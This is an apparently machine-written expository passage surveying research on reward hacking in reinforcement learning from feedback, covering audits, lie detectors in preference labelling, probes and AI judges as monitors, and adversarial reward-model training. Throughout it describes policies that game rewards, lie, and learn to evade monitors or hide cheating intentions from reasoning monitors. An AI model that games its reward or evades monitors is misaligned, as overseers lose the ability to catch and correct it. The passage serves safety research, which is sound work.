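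The technique is a *doubly robust* estimator, meaning that it combines two models and gives the right answer with enough data if either model is correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) applies the idea to RLHF, where the two models are the model of people's preferences and the estimate of the reference policy. In a random audit, one of the two models is the audit rate, which is correct by design because the developer sets it.

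Overall error rates alone are much less useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects right-or-wrong rewards by subtracting the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and dividing by J. The corrected rewards are unbiased, but the correction shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts, so GRPO's normalised advantages don't change. To change which responses training reinforces, the developer needs audits of individual responses or error rates for different kinds of response.

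Other studies plan how to divide a labelling budget:

- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels to train a first reward model and to guide AI labelling of similar pairs, which often costs 10 to 100 times less than full human annotation. It suggests that roughly 100,000 carefully selected human-labelled pairs are enough for this first stage.
- *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) buys correct answers during reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy writes a group of responses to every prompt, and the method selects some prompts for true labels. For the others, it derives a provisional label from the group's own responses.
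- *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) selects a fixed number of situations from recorded data, keeps their reward labels to train a reward model, and judges the selection by how well the resulting policy performs.

Keeping an audit's label as training data for the reward model can improve the model's scores on many later responses, whereas using the audit only to trigger a penalty affects one update.

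### Audits of real and simulated training runs

Audits can also show whether a run has a problem at all. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), the Accio Team audited Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for office work. The team reviewed complete records of the model's actions, because a final answer may not reveal how the model obtained it. Automatic detectors first flagged signs such as a high reward after very little work. A second stage reviewed every record in the context of its task, and every suspicious case received another independent review. For high-risk cases, the team then compared the verdict with the raw sequence of actions. It confirmed a case only if a specific action had manipulated the evaluation.

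The latest audit confirmed four cases of exploitation in 4,352 records, all from repeated attempts at the same task. A random 5% audit would have covered 218 records and found 0.2 cases on average, with an 81% chance of finding none. Finding none in those 218 records would still have been consistent with an exploitation rate of up to about 1.4%, or 60 cases across all the records. But because the four cases shared a task, auditors who found one could have looked for the rest among the other attempts at that task.

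The team concluded that flawed tasks and graders caused most of the exploitation it observed. Some tasks required tools that did not work, so the model could earn reward by making up a plausible answer. In other cases, the model found reference answers in public repositories. Selecting training tasks by the model's success rate can make exploitation worse, since an impossible task looks usable if the model passes it by cheating. The team therefore applies the same audits to data selection. The count of four is a minimum because cases with missing evidence remain unconfirmed.

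Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used audits to date the start of exploitation. An AI judge following a written rubric rewarded their policy, Qwen3-4B. They added a 0.5 bonus for one planted feature, such as self-praise. They defined the start as the step at which the bonus had visibly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. Because that step depends on the thresholds, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result as the reference.

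An AI agent then examined the responses and total scores without access to the bonus. It compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change happened. A simpler monitor used the same language model but judged three responses at each of 16 fixed steps.

| Training task and planted feature | Reference step | Range across thresholds | Agent | Simple monitor |
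|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | missed |
| Health, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | missed |

The agent's largest error was in the format run, where its date was 82 steps late. The feature in that run, a rigid three-part structure, spread slowly, so the reference date is uncertain and the agent's answer falls within the range. But a developer who returned to the policy from just before step 383 might keep one that had already begun to exploit the judge. The two dates outside the range were only five and six steps early, so a developer who relied on them would lose little training.

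The monitor's three misses suggest that auditors should compare responses over time. A polite closing phrase looks harmless in a single response, but it is evidence of exploitation if it appears in most late responses and few early ones. The comparison includes only runs with a planted feature that the policy learnt to exploit, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without exploitation.

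### When the auditor is fooled

All these methods inherit the auditor's mistakes. If flattery earns 2 undeserved points from the reward model and 1.5 from the auditor, an unbiased correction removes only half a point. Auditing more responses makes the correction less noisy but leaves the other 1.5 points in place. A penalty also fails if the auditor passes every flattering answer, because J is then zero for flattery.

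Even execution tests can give wrong results. If a developer had used the larger test suites from Zhang's experiment as an audit and penalised every failure, they would have penalised many programs because of faulty tests or invalid inputs.

Stronger policies may also be harder to audit. In a small follow-up, Zhang found that two leading language models were poor at recognising when their own programs had passed the tests but were wrong. Even the best judge did much worse on these programs than on a weaker model's mistakes. Zhang also cites a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the need for true labels by at most half, whatever statistical correction is used. People may therefore still have to do much of the labelling when an AI model audits a policy of similar ability.

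A second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Wang and colleagues' study, five authors independently rated how visible the planted feature was in 120 responses, and all five agreed on 85. They had received a definition of the feature and practised on examples, so their agreement shows that people can recognise a described exploit consistently, but it gives little evidence about whether they would have noticed the exploit without the description.

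## When the policy learns where the check errs

A check makes *patterned errors* when it consistently misjudges a recognisable kind of response. For example, an auditor might approve every flattering answer, or a detector might always miss a kind of exploit that was left out of its training examples. An exploit that is consistently missed keeps its full reward, so training makes it more common. Random misses don't favour any one kind of exploit, because the check may catch the next response of the same kind.

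### How accuracy can fall during training

Suppose a policy has found two exploits. Each earns 2 extra points, and a flag costs 4.

| | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exploitative responses before training | 90% | 10% |
| Share that the check flags | 95% | 5% |
| Average gain after the penalty | −1.8 | +1.8 |

No penalty can deter exploit B, because the check flags it no more often than it flags legitimate responses. Yet before training, the check flags 86% of exploitative responses, so if its FPR is 5%, J is 0.81 and a penalty of 4 looks more than sufficient. With that penalty, even at a very high KL coefficient of 1, the optimum multiplies B's odds relative to A by e^3.6, or about 37. B grows from a tenth of the exploitative responses to four-fifths. The TPR falls from 86% to 23% because the mix of responses has changed, although the check still gives each response the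 same verdict.

Testing a detector before training can't show whether the policy will learn to exploit the detector's errors. In one experiment by Wong and colleagues, the policy wrote biographies and could earn extra reward by inventing facts. The detector recognised 68% of the exploitative examples in a labelled dataset, but only about 30% of the exploits that emerged during training.

Detectors that read the policy's own features have a further weakness, because those features change during training.

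### A lie detector in the labelling process

The penalties and gates in earlier sections change a reward during reinforcement learning, but a check can also act earlier, when annotators compare responses to produce the reward model's training data. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They imagined a developer with cheap annotators, who prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to it, and expensive annotators, who recognise every lie. Whenever the detector flags a response, an expensive annotator reviews it.

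Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question, and two responses, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's internal log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

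The researchers simulated the annotators by assigning a reward to each response and converting the rewards into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

- +2 for a lie that the detector misses
- +1 for a truthful response
- −1 for a lie that the detector flags

The detector was a simple classifier trained on 5% of the examples, using features from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of truthful responses, it caught about 68% of the lies, and with one that flagged 1%, it caught about 91%. A developer who wants to pay for few unnecessary reviews therefore has a reason to accept more missed lies.

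They then trained a reward model on the simulated choices and used GRPO to train a policy on its scores. The experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF than most studies of detectors because the reward came from a learned reward model. The detector affected only the labels. For comparison, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model or new responses from the policy. GPT-4o judged whether the final responses were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

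With GRPO, how often the policy lied depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate (TPR). Once the TPR fell below about 75%, more than 85% of the policy's responses were deceptive, compared with 22% for the original model. (Other passages of the paper put the threshold nearer 70% or 60%.) In a sample of 100 prompts, a policy trained with a TPR of 95% lied in 8% of responses, and one trained with a TPR of 57% lied in 93%. The detector used for labelling missed nearly all of the deceptive policies' lies. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of responses at realistic TPRs, and this rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

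### Why catching a third of the lies was not enough

If the detector missed lies at random, the average reward for a lie would be

TPR × (−1) + (1 − TPR) × 2 = 2 − 3 × TPR

A truthful response earns 1, so lying would stop paying once the TPR exceeded one third.

The policy doesn't receive these rewards directly, because its reward model learns from the annotators' choices. Calculating from those choices gives nearly the same answer. Under the formula, an annotator prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, Cundy and Gleave give about 5%, but their stated rewards imply 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. A figure of 5% would require a reward close to −2 for a detected lie. Annotators would choose the truth more often than the lie once the TPR passed 0.38 with the 12% figure, or 0.34 with the 5% figure. Both thresholds are well below 0.7, so the discrepancy can't explain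 why policies were still lying at that TPR.

The detector gives the same text the same verdict every time, so a reward model may learn to predict which lies the detector misses. If it predicted this perfectly, it would score those lies 2 and the truth 1, and lying would earn more reward than telling the truth at any TPR below 100%. The observed threshold lies between one third and 100%, as one would expect if the reward model only partly learnt the pattern of misses.

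Results from a second kind of reward model support this explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained it on the assigned rewards instead of on the choices, which made it easier to learn the difference between detected and undetected lies. They report that the TPR needed for an honest policy then rose from about 60% to about 75%. This reward model recognised roughly 35% of the undetected lies when the detector's TPR was 88%, and 55% when it was 70%. A less accurate detector leaves more undetected lies to learn from. With 58,500 pairs for preference learning, about 7,000 remain in the data at a TPR of 88% and about 17,500 at 70%.

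Between those two TPRs, the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement explains the whole increase. Reinforcement learning may account for some of the rest, because it could turn a small change in what the reward model has learnt into a large change in the policy. Suppose undetected lies make up 5% of the reference model's responses and the KL coefficient is 0.1, as in Cundy and Gleave's main runs. If such lies earn 0.2 points more reward than truthful responses, their share rises to 28% at the optimum. If they earn 0.5 points more, it rises to 89%.

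The detector here read the original model's features, which stayed fixed throughout. Freezing a check, as Adversarial Reward Auditing does with its auditor, prevents training from changing it, but the policy can still learn to write responses the check misses.

### Less exploration or a stronger KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave attribute DPO's lower deception rate mainly to its lack of exploration. GRPO can reinforce a lie that the reward model scores highly as soon as the policy produces it. DPO trains on only one fixed pair of responses per prompt, so it can learn the annotators' general preference for undetected lies but gets little information about how to write one for a particular question. However, DPO usually produces weaker models than GRPO, and the dataset has no measure of response quality that would show how much quality is lost in exchange for the honesty.

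The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a TPR of about 68%, deception fell towards zero as the researchers raised the KL coefficient. With a coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed, and responses were much less varied. At a TPR of about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference, and DPO policies lied in fewer than 10% of responses at every coefficient tested.

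A strong KL penalty may be hard to keep in practice. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers now use ever smaller coefficients when they train reasoning models. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, though all became mostly honest at TPRs above 0.9. Detectors for larger models were more accurate, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn a detector's mistakes.

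Cost still gives developers a reason to use detectors. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies. Cundy and Gleave estimate that training a detector on 300 known lies and reviewing everything it flags would take about 18,000 expensive labels and catch 80% of the lies. Using those labels on randomly chosen responses would catch 15%, well under the one-third threshold. The detector keeps this advantage only if the policy doesn't learn where the detector errs.

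The researchers also tried giving every flagged response −1 without a review. In their main setting, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, this would save 48,600 expensive labels. Preliminary results were similar to the main ones for TPRs between 50% and 90%, but deception rose again above 90%. Reaching such a high TPR requires a low threshold, so the detector also flags many truthful responses. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these false flags give the reward model extra information about the detector.

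### Random and patterned errors in the same task

To test the effect of patterned errors directly, Wong and colleagues compared a real check with one that errs equally often at random. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, using ten random seeds for each setup. The coding and medical runs lasted 400 steps, and the biography runs lasted 200. None of the rewards came from a trained preference model.

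| Task | Reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 point if an AI judge finds the answer consistent with a physician's, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
| Biographies | Scores for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counted twice | Inventing facts |

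The coding runs used two real monitors. One was a probe that read the policy's own features and was trained on examples of deception and sycophancy unrelated to the coding task. The other was an AI judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of reward hacking but not of the loophole. A flagged response lost 3 points. Most runs with either monitor still ended in reward hacking. The policy solved slightly more problems than the untrained model after training with the judge, and slightly fewer after training with the probe.

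The simulated monitors used the correct labels with some flipped at random, so their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, and the policies trained with them solved at least as many problems.

The expected rewards help interpret this result. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty. When hacking took off, honest attempts passed about 35% of the time, so they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average. The next table subtracts the average penalty from both figures. For the two real monitors, it uses error rates that Wong and colleagues measured on labelled coding responses, and assumes the errors are random.

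| Monitor | TPR | FPR | J | Hack | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| AI judge | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Wong and colleagues give the same two figures for the 90% monitor, 0.8 and about 1.25. They say its false flags fall on correct attempts, but that would lower the figure for honest attempts by only about 0.1 points, to 1.45. The 1.25 figure is right if the monitor flags 10% of all honest attempts, as random label flips would.

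Only the 90% monitor makes an average hack worse than an average honest attempt. The probe would have been too weak to deter hacking even with random errors, so its failure alone doesn't show that the policy learnt its mistakes. The comparison with the simulated 70% monitor is more informative. The probe has almost the same J as that monitor and the judge's J is considerably higher, yet neither real monitor did better than the simulated one. Separate measurements also showed that both real monitors lost accuracy during training, with the judge's accuracy dropping by 43% on three of the runs that used it.

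### Heavy penalties, light penalties and screening

To see how hard a developer should penalise flagged responses, Wong and colleagues defined *monitor reward dominance* as the average size of the penalty divided by the average size of the remaining reward, measured over the first 20 steps. For example, if the task reward averages 1.1 points and a penalty of 3 falls on 10% of responses, the dominance is 0.3/1.1, or 0.27. Hacking has not yet emerged in those steps, so most penalties fall on legitimate responses, and the measure mainly reflects the false positive rate and the size of the penalty.

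Higher dominance was correlated with less hacking (−0.65). When penalties were small or infrequent, the policy learnt to hack despite them, without needing to evade the monitor first. Higher dominance was also correlated with more evasion of the probe, but more weakly (magnitude 0.24).

In the setup with the heaviest penalty, the monitor supplied most of the reward. It subtracted up to 6 points in proportion to the probe's suspicion score, so nearly every response lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote responses that only kept the penalty low. The researchers counted these runs as failures even though they contained no ordinary reward hacking.

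A low flag rate can also be misleading, because the probe may have become worse at detecting hacks. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never learnt to hack. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of the policy's responses at first, and almost none by step 400. By then, its true positive rate on known hacks from other runs had also dropped from 89% to 48%. If the policy had started to hack later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

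Screening drops flagged responses from the update instead of giving them a negative advantage, so the policy learns less about the monitor. With the probe as the monitor, screening kept the policy's features from shifting to evade detection. Some runs still ended in hacking, through responses the probe had misjudged from the start. Screening did not help when the judge was the monitor.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the test function and failed the real tests. A response that replaced the function but contained a correct solution stayed in the update and earned full reward. Failed attempts to replace it also stayed in, although they earned at most the 0.5 points for code that compiles. The policy therefore kept learning to replace the function, and the screening never penalised the successful hacks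 that followed. A developer can reduce this problem by flagging the suspicious behaviour whatever its outcome, as the detector labels in Jiang and colleagues' study also suggest.

### Stronger judges and easier problems

Accuracy on labelled examples was a poor guide to choosing a judge. On coding responses collected in advance, Qwen3 235B was 85.7% accurate and GLM 5.1, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 85.2% accurate. But policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B, and hacked less often. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy as training went on, though Wong and colleagues tested only four. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

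They also trained a probe on hacks from the task itself, taken from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the policy never learned to hack and the probe stayed accurate. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the policy changed in ways that made the probe less accurate. Few developers could afford to train a large model once without a probe and then repeat the same run with a probe trained on the resulting hacks.

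Making the problems easier reduces the incentive to hack by raising the reward for honest attempts. If the policy solves a problem with probability s, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s on average before penalties, so a successful hack earns 3 × (1 − s) more. That gap is 2.4 points at s = 0.2 and about 1.5 at s = 0.49. With the 90% accurate monitor, hacking still has the higher expected reward on any problem that the policy solves less than a fifth of the time. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so an average success rate of 35% does not stop training from favoring hacks on the hardest problems.

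The results were consistent with this arithmetic. Without a monitor, the policy hacked in every run on the standard problems, which had an initial success rate of 20%. On an easier set with an initial rate of 49%, it hacked in 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay the exploit. However, a developer can't always choose easy problems, since the policy may need to learn from hard ones.

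Wong and colleagues applied these lessons together to the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more exploits and replaced the hardest prompts with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge and, for the probes, switched from penalties to screening. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of reward hacking compared with unmonitored training.

| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
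|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | no reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical questions, judge | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level seen when training without the loophole, and the probe's version reduced performance by only 1.2 points. The probe was still a weak detector. With a lower threshold, it caught 75% of exploits instead of 18%, but it also screened out 48% of legitimate responses instead of 10%. The researchers also set this threshold using labelled examples from the task, which a developer facing an unknown exploit wouldn't have.

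The biography probe remained ineffective, and the easier prompts and the screening made matters slightly worse on that task. The improved judge stopped the policy from filling biographies with invented facts, but the fact-checker could confirm only 32% of their claims on average, compared with 49% for biographies from training without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some effect on performance.

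### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Much of the caution about training against checks comes from an older result. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they act. These models sometimes state in their reasoning that they intend to cheat. While one of OpenAI's most advanced models of the time was in training, a monitor based on GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances of two widespread coding exploits when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions and final outputs.

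The researchers then made a monitor part of the reward for a less advanced model. The model had to repair small software projects, and it could edit the tests, though it was told not to. It earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor, which read only the reasoning, raised no flag. A flag therefore removed the whole reward. As in Wong and colleagues' coding task, the underlying reward came from tests.

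Under light optimisation, the model trained with the monitor produced more honest solutions than one trained without it and cheated no more often. With further training, it still cheated less than the unmonitored model, but at a substantial rate, and the monitor's true positive rate fell to nearly zero because the model had learnt to cheat without revealing the intention in its reasoning. The same monitor could still catch the unmonitored model, which stated its intention openly.

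Baker and colleagues also compared training against the monitor with training without it and then using it to reject flagged answers, allowing up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the two approaches let through equally few cheating solutions, and the model trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly. After about a quarter of the training, the approach that trained against the monitor let through many more cheating solutions, while the rate for the other stayed low. A developer could stop before that point only with a reliable measure of cheating, which these researchers had because they had built the loophole themselves.

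Later studies have found evasion under other conditions. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues in which the monitor saw only the outputs, and the reasoning still became less informative. They also cite two studies in which models evaded probes that read their internals, either when the probe's verdict was the main part of the reward or when training optimised directly against the probe. In Wong and colleagues' own coding runs, evasion also occurred under an ordinary penalty added to a task reward. Their policy wrote no reasoning before its answers, so its evasion involved no pressure on written reasoning.

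### Whether to train against a check at all

The alternative is to keep the check out of training and use it only to judge the result. The online post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for this with an analogy. Someone looking for a French speaker can ask passers-by to translate a phrase, and those who succeed probably speak French. But if a poster announces a large prize for the translation in advance, people who speak no French will look it up, and a correct answer no longer indicates that someone speaks the language. Training against a check is like putting up the poster. The post is about detecting misaligned models, but the reasoning also applies to exploits of a reward model.

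Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce an exploitative policy, and a held-out check passes 90% of the good runs and 30% of the exploitative ones. Keeping only the runs that pass raises the share of good runs from 50% to 75%. The check remains this useful because training never rewarded a policy for passing it.

Held-out checks can still fail if developers use them repeatedly. If every run is exploitative and the developer keeps retraining until one passes, there is a 97% chance that one will pass within ten independent runs. Selecting among runs puts far less pressure on the check than reinforcement learning does, though. Choosing one run out of 16 conveys at most 4 bits of information about the check's mistakes, whereas each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs exposed the policy to verdicts on about 100,000 responses. OpenAI also used its monitor to find and repair faulty training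 tasks. Baker and colleagues worry that this might gradually favour exploits the monitor couldn't see, although they had found no evidence of it.

The post also discusses the objection that good outcomes may be rare and detectors poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. In that situation, the developer mostly learns from a held-out check that something is wrong, without getting a better policy. A penalty at least changes the policy, and in Wong and colleagues' best medical runs it removed nearly all of the excess sycophancy.

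A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a fixed division between the two uses. It points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signals of alignment, some more useful in training and others better held in reserve. The signals left out of training determine how well a developer can measure the outcome. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes training against detectors as a useful way to study how to remove misalignment, and more useful the more robust the detector is. If a detector raises fewer flags after training, the developer needs a second source of evidence to tell whether the behaviour has gone or the detector no longer recognises it, as with the probe whose TPR fell to 48%.

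That second source has to make different errors from the first. In the three runs where Qwen3 235B lost 43% of its accuracy, Wong and colleagues also tested three judges from other developers that were not used in training. Their accuracy dropped by 30 to 34%. The policies had largely learnt to evade these judges too, as one would expect if the judges' errors are correlated. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate.

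Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring even when a developer follows all their other advice. The results with the three judges suggest choosing a held-out check of a different type from the one used in training. A developer who trains against an AI judge could reserve the policy's written reasoning, hidden tests or a random human audit for evaluation. Baker and colleagues found that training against the reasoning gave a better model at first, so reserving it means giving up that gain. They call this loss a "monitorability tax" and think it may be worth accepting.

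## Retraining the reward model or limiting the policy's drift

Penalties, gates and screening leave the reward model's faults in place, so they have to catch the same exploit every time the policy produces it. A developer can instead correct the reward model, or try to keep the policy to responses that it scores accurately. Retraining can remove an error permanently, but only if the new training data are correct. Limiting the policy's drift needs no new labels, but it restrains improvements as well as exploits.

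### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for exploits before the policy finds them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a language model that writes responses which one reward model scores highly and a second scores low. The adversary's reward is

r₁ − λ × r₂

where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from the second one, both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This applies only if r₁ is above the average for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the adversary gets a much lower reward.

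The researchers tried λ from 8 to 12. Suppose the two models score one response 3 and 1, and another 1 and −1. The gap is 2 in both cases, but only the second response has a negative score. With λ = 10, the adversary gets a reward of −7 for the first response and 11 for the second. When the researchers weighted the two scores equally instead, the share of attacks that produced a clearly bad response with an above-average score fell from 93% to 16%.

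The method keeps only the responses with unusually large disagreement and makes each one the rejected half of a new training pair. The preferred half is an above-average response from the starting policy. The method adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrains the reward model from scratch, and attacks it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

No person labels these pairs, so the labels are correct only if the adversarial responses really are worse. Four annotators checked 50 attacks on each of three public reward models. They agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nvidia model to long answers with gibberish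 in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a developer has to repeat the search for each reward model.

In experiments with a gold model, Adv-RM only slightly improved a run's best score but prevented most of the later decline. With reward models trained on human preferences, AI judges found that training stayed useful for two to three times as many steps. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar.

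These results also bear on the ensemble penalties discussed earlier. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among the starting policy's responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the adversary's (−0.70). Extreme disagreement is thus good evidence of a bad response, while penalizing ordinary disagreement mostly adds noise.

Adv-RM can't find an error that both reward models share. If both give a padded answer a score of 2, the adversary's reward for writing it is 2 − 20 = −18. The adversary's gibberish also differs from what ordinary training tends to produce. When the researchers trained a policy for three times the useful number of steps, its responses fooled the reward model in only about 8% of cases, because many were still good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

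### When a flagged response makes a good training pair

A developer can turn any flagged response into the rejected half of a pair, whichever check flagged it. The Bradley-Terry loss then pushes the two scores apart with a strength of

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(rejected) − r(preferred))))

The push is 0.95 if the reward model scores the rejected response 3 points above the preferred one, and 0.05 if it scores the rejected response 3 points below. An exploit with a badly inflated score is therefore one of the most useful examples a developer can add. But if the check mistakenly flags a good response that scores 3 points above a worse partner, the model gets the same push of 0.95 in the wrong direction.

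A mistaken pair can lower the scores of all similar responses for the rest of training. The original comparisons may outweigh false flags scattered across unrelated responses, but if the check regularly flags good answers in an unfamiliar style, the reward model learns to score that style lower. Early in training, when most flags may be false, the pairs need checking before use.

A flagged response is best paired with a response to the same prompt that is similar in length and lacks only the fault. If the flagged response is long and flattering and its partner is short and frank, the reward model can fit the label by penalizing length instead of flattery. Reviewing the pairs by hand is feasible because few are needed. At ten minutes each, 1,000 pairs take about 170 hours.

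### Reweighting the original comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without new labels or new responses. The original comparisons involve responses from the starting policy, and the policy writes fewer and fewer like them as it changes. The method gives each pair an *importance weight*:

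w = (π(a) × π(b)) / (π₁(a) × π₁(b))

Here a and b are the two responses, π is the current policy's probability of writing each one, and π₁ is the starting policy's. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write a and twice as likely to write b, the pair counts six times. With unlimited data, weighted training finds the reward model that best fits human preferences between the current policy's responses, while unweighted training finds the one that best fits preferences between the starting policy's responses. The two models can differ because no reward model fits human preferences for every pair of responses.

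In practice the weights vary far too much. If each of a response's 50 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes 117 times as likely, so a handful of pairs could dominate the training. The researchers therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. By that formula, a pair that has become a million times more likely gets a weight of 1.002, and one that has become a million times less likely gets 0.986, so the reward model trains on almost the same data as before.

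On summarisation with Pythia 1B, the method still raised the win rate under the gold model from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549.

Much of this gain probably comes from another part of the method. Each time they retrain the reward model, the researchers also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They tested the parts separately with Pythia 1B, in one run each:

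| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. The comparison doesn't include retraining the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining 4 or so points may not come from the weights either. Retraining alone could interrupt an exploit, because a new reward model makes somewhat different random errors from the old one.

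The method requires the original comparisons and the starting policy's probabilities for both responses in each pair. People using someone else's reward model often lack these. The method also can't correct a bias that the annotators share, such as a preference for flattery.

### What a KL penalty restrains

A KL penalty requires only a reference model, which has to process each response once. It doesn't require preference data or knowledge of the reward model's errors.

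With β = 0.5, a 1-point lead in score multiplies the odds of a kind of response by 7.4 at the optimum, whether the point reflects better quality or a scoring error. Doubling β reduces the factor to 2.7 in both cases. But a stronger penalty helps when the exploit raises the score more than the improvement does. If the exploit adds 3 points and the improvement adds 1, doubling β cuts the exploit's factor from 403 to 20.

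The KL penalty for making a kind of response more common depends on how often the starting policy wrote it. Raising the share of flattering responses from 10% to 69% without otherwise changing the policy gives a KL divergence of about 1, which is a penalty of 0.1 points per response if β is 0.1. If the policy instead learns to always use an excellent kind of explanation that it originally wrote one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 and the penalty is 1.4 points. A KL penalty is therefore a poor defence against flattery, which the starting policy often writes, although it works well against gibberish, which that policy almost never writes.

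*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. The paper also cites recent large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty. Those runs trained models to reason, often with rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence that a developer can drop the penalty when using a learned reward model.

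### When to stop

Early stopping ends training before exploitation outweighs improvement. It keeps every change made up to that point, good or bad, and gives up every later one. If an exploit becomes common before the policy has learnt the task, no stopping point gives the developer a policy that can do the task and doesn't use the exploit.

The developer also needs a reliable sign that quality has peaked. Miao and colleagues suggest using the outliers in their compressed representation. A fixed number of steps would not work well. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) repeated their procedure three times with a KL penalty and stopped each run according to its win rate, which happened after 20, 30 and 41 minutes.

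### Steering the policy towards flat optima

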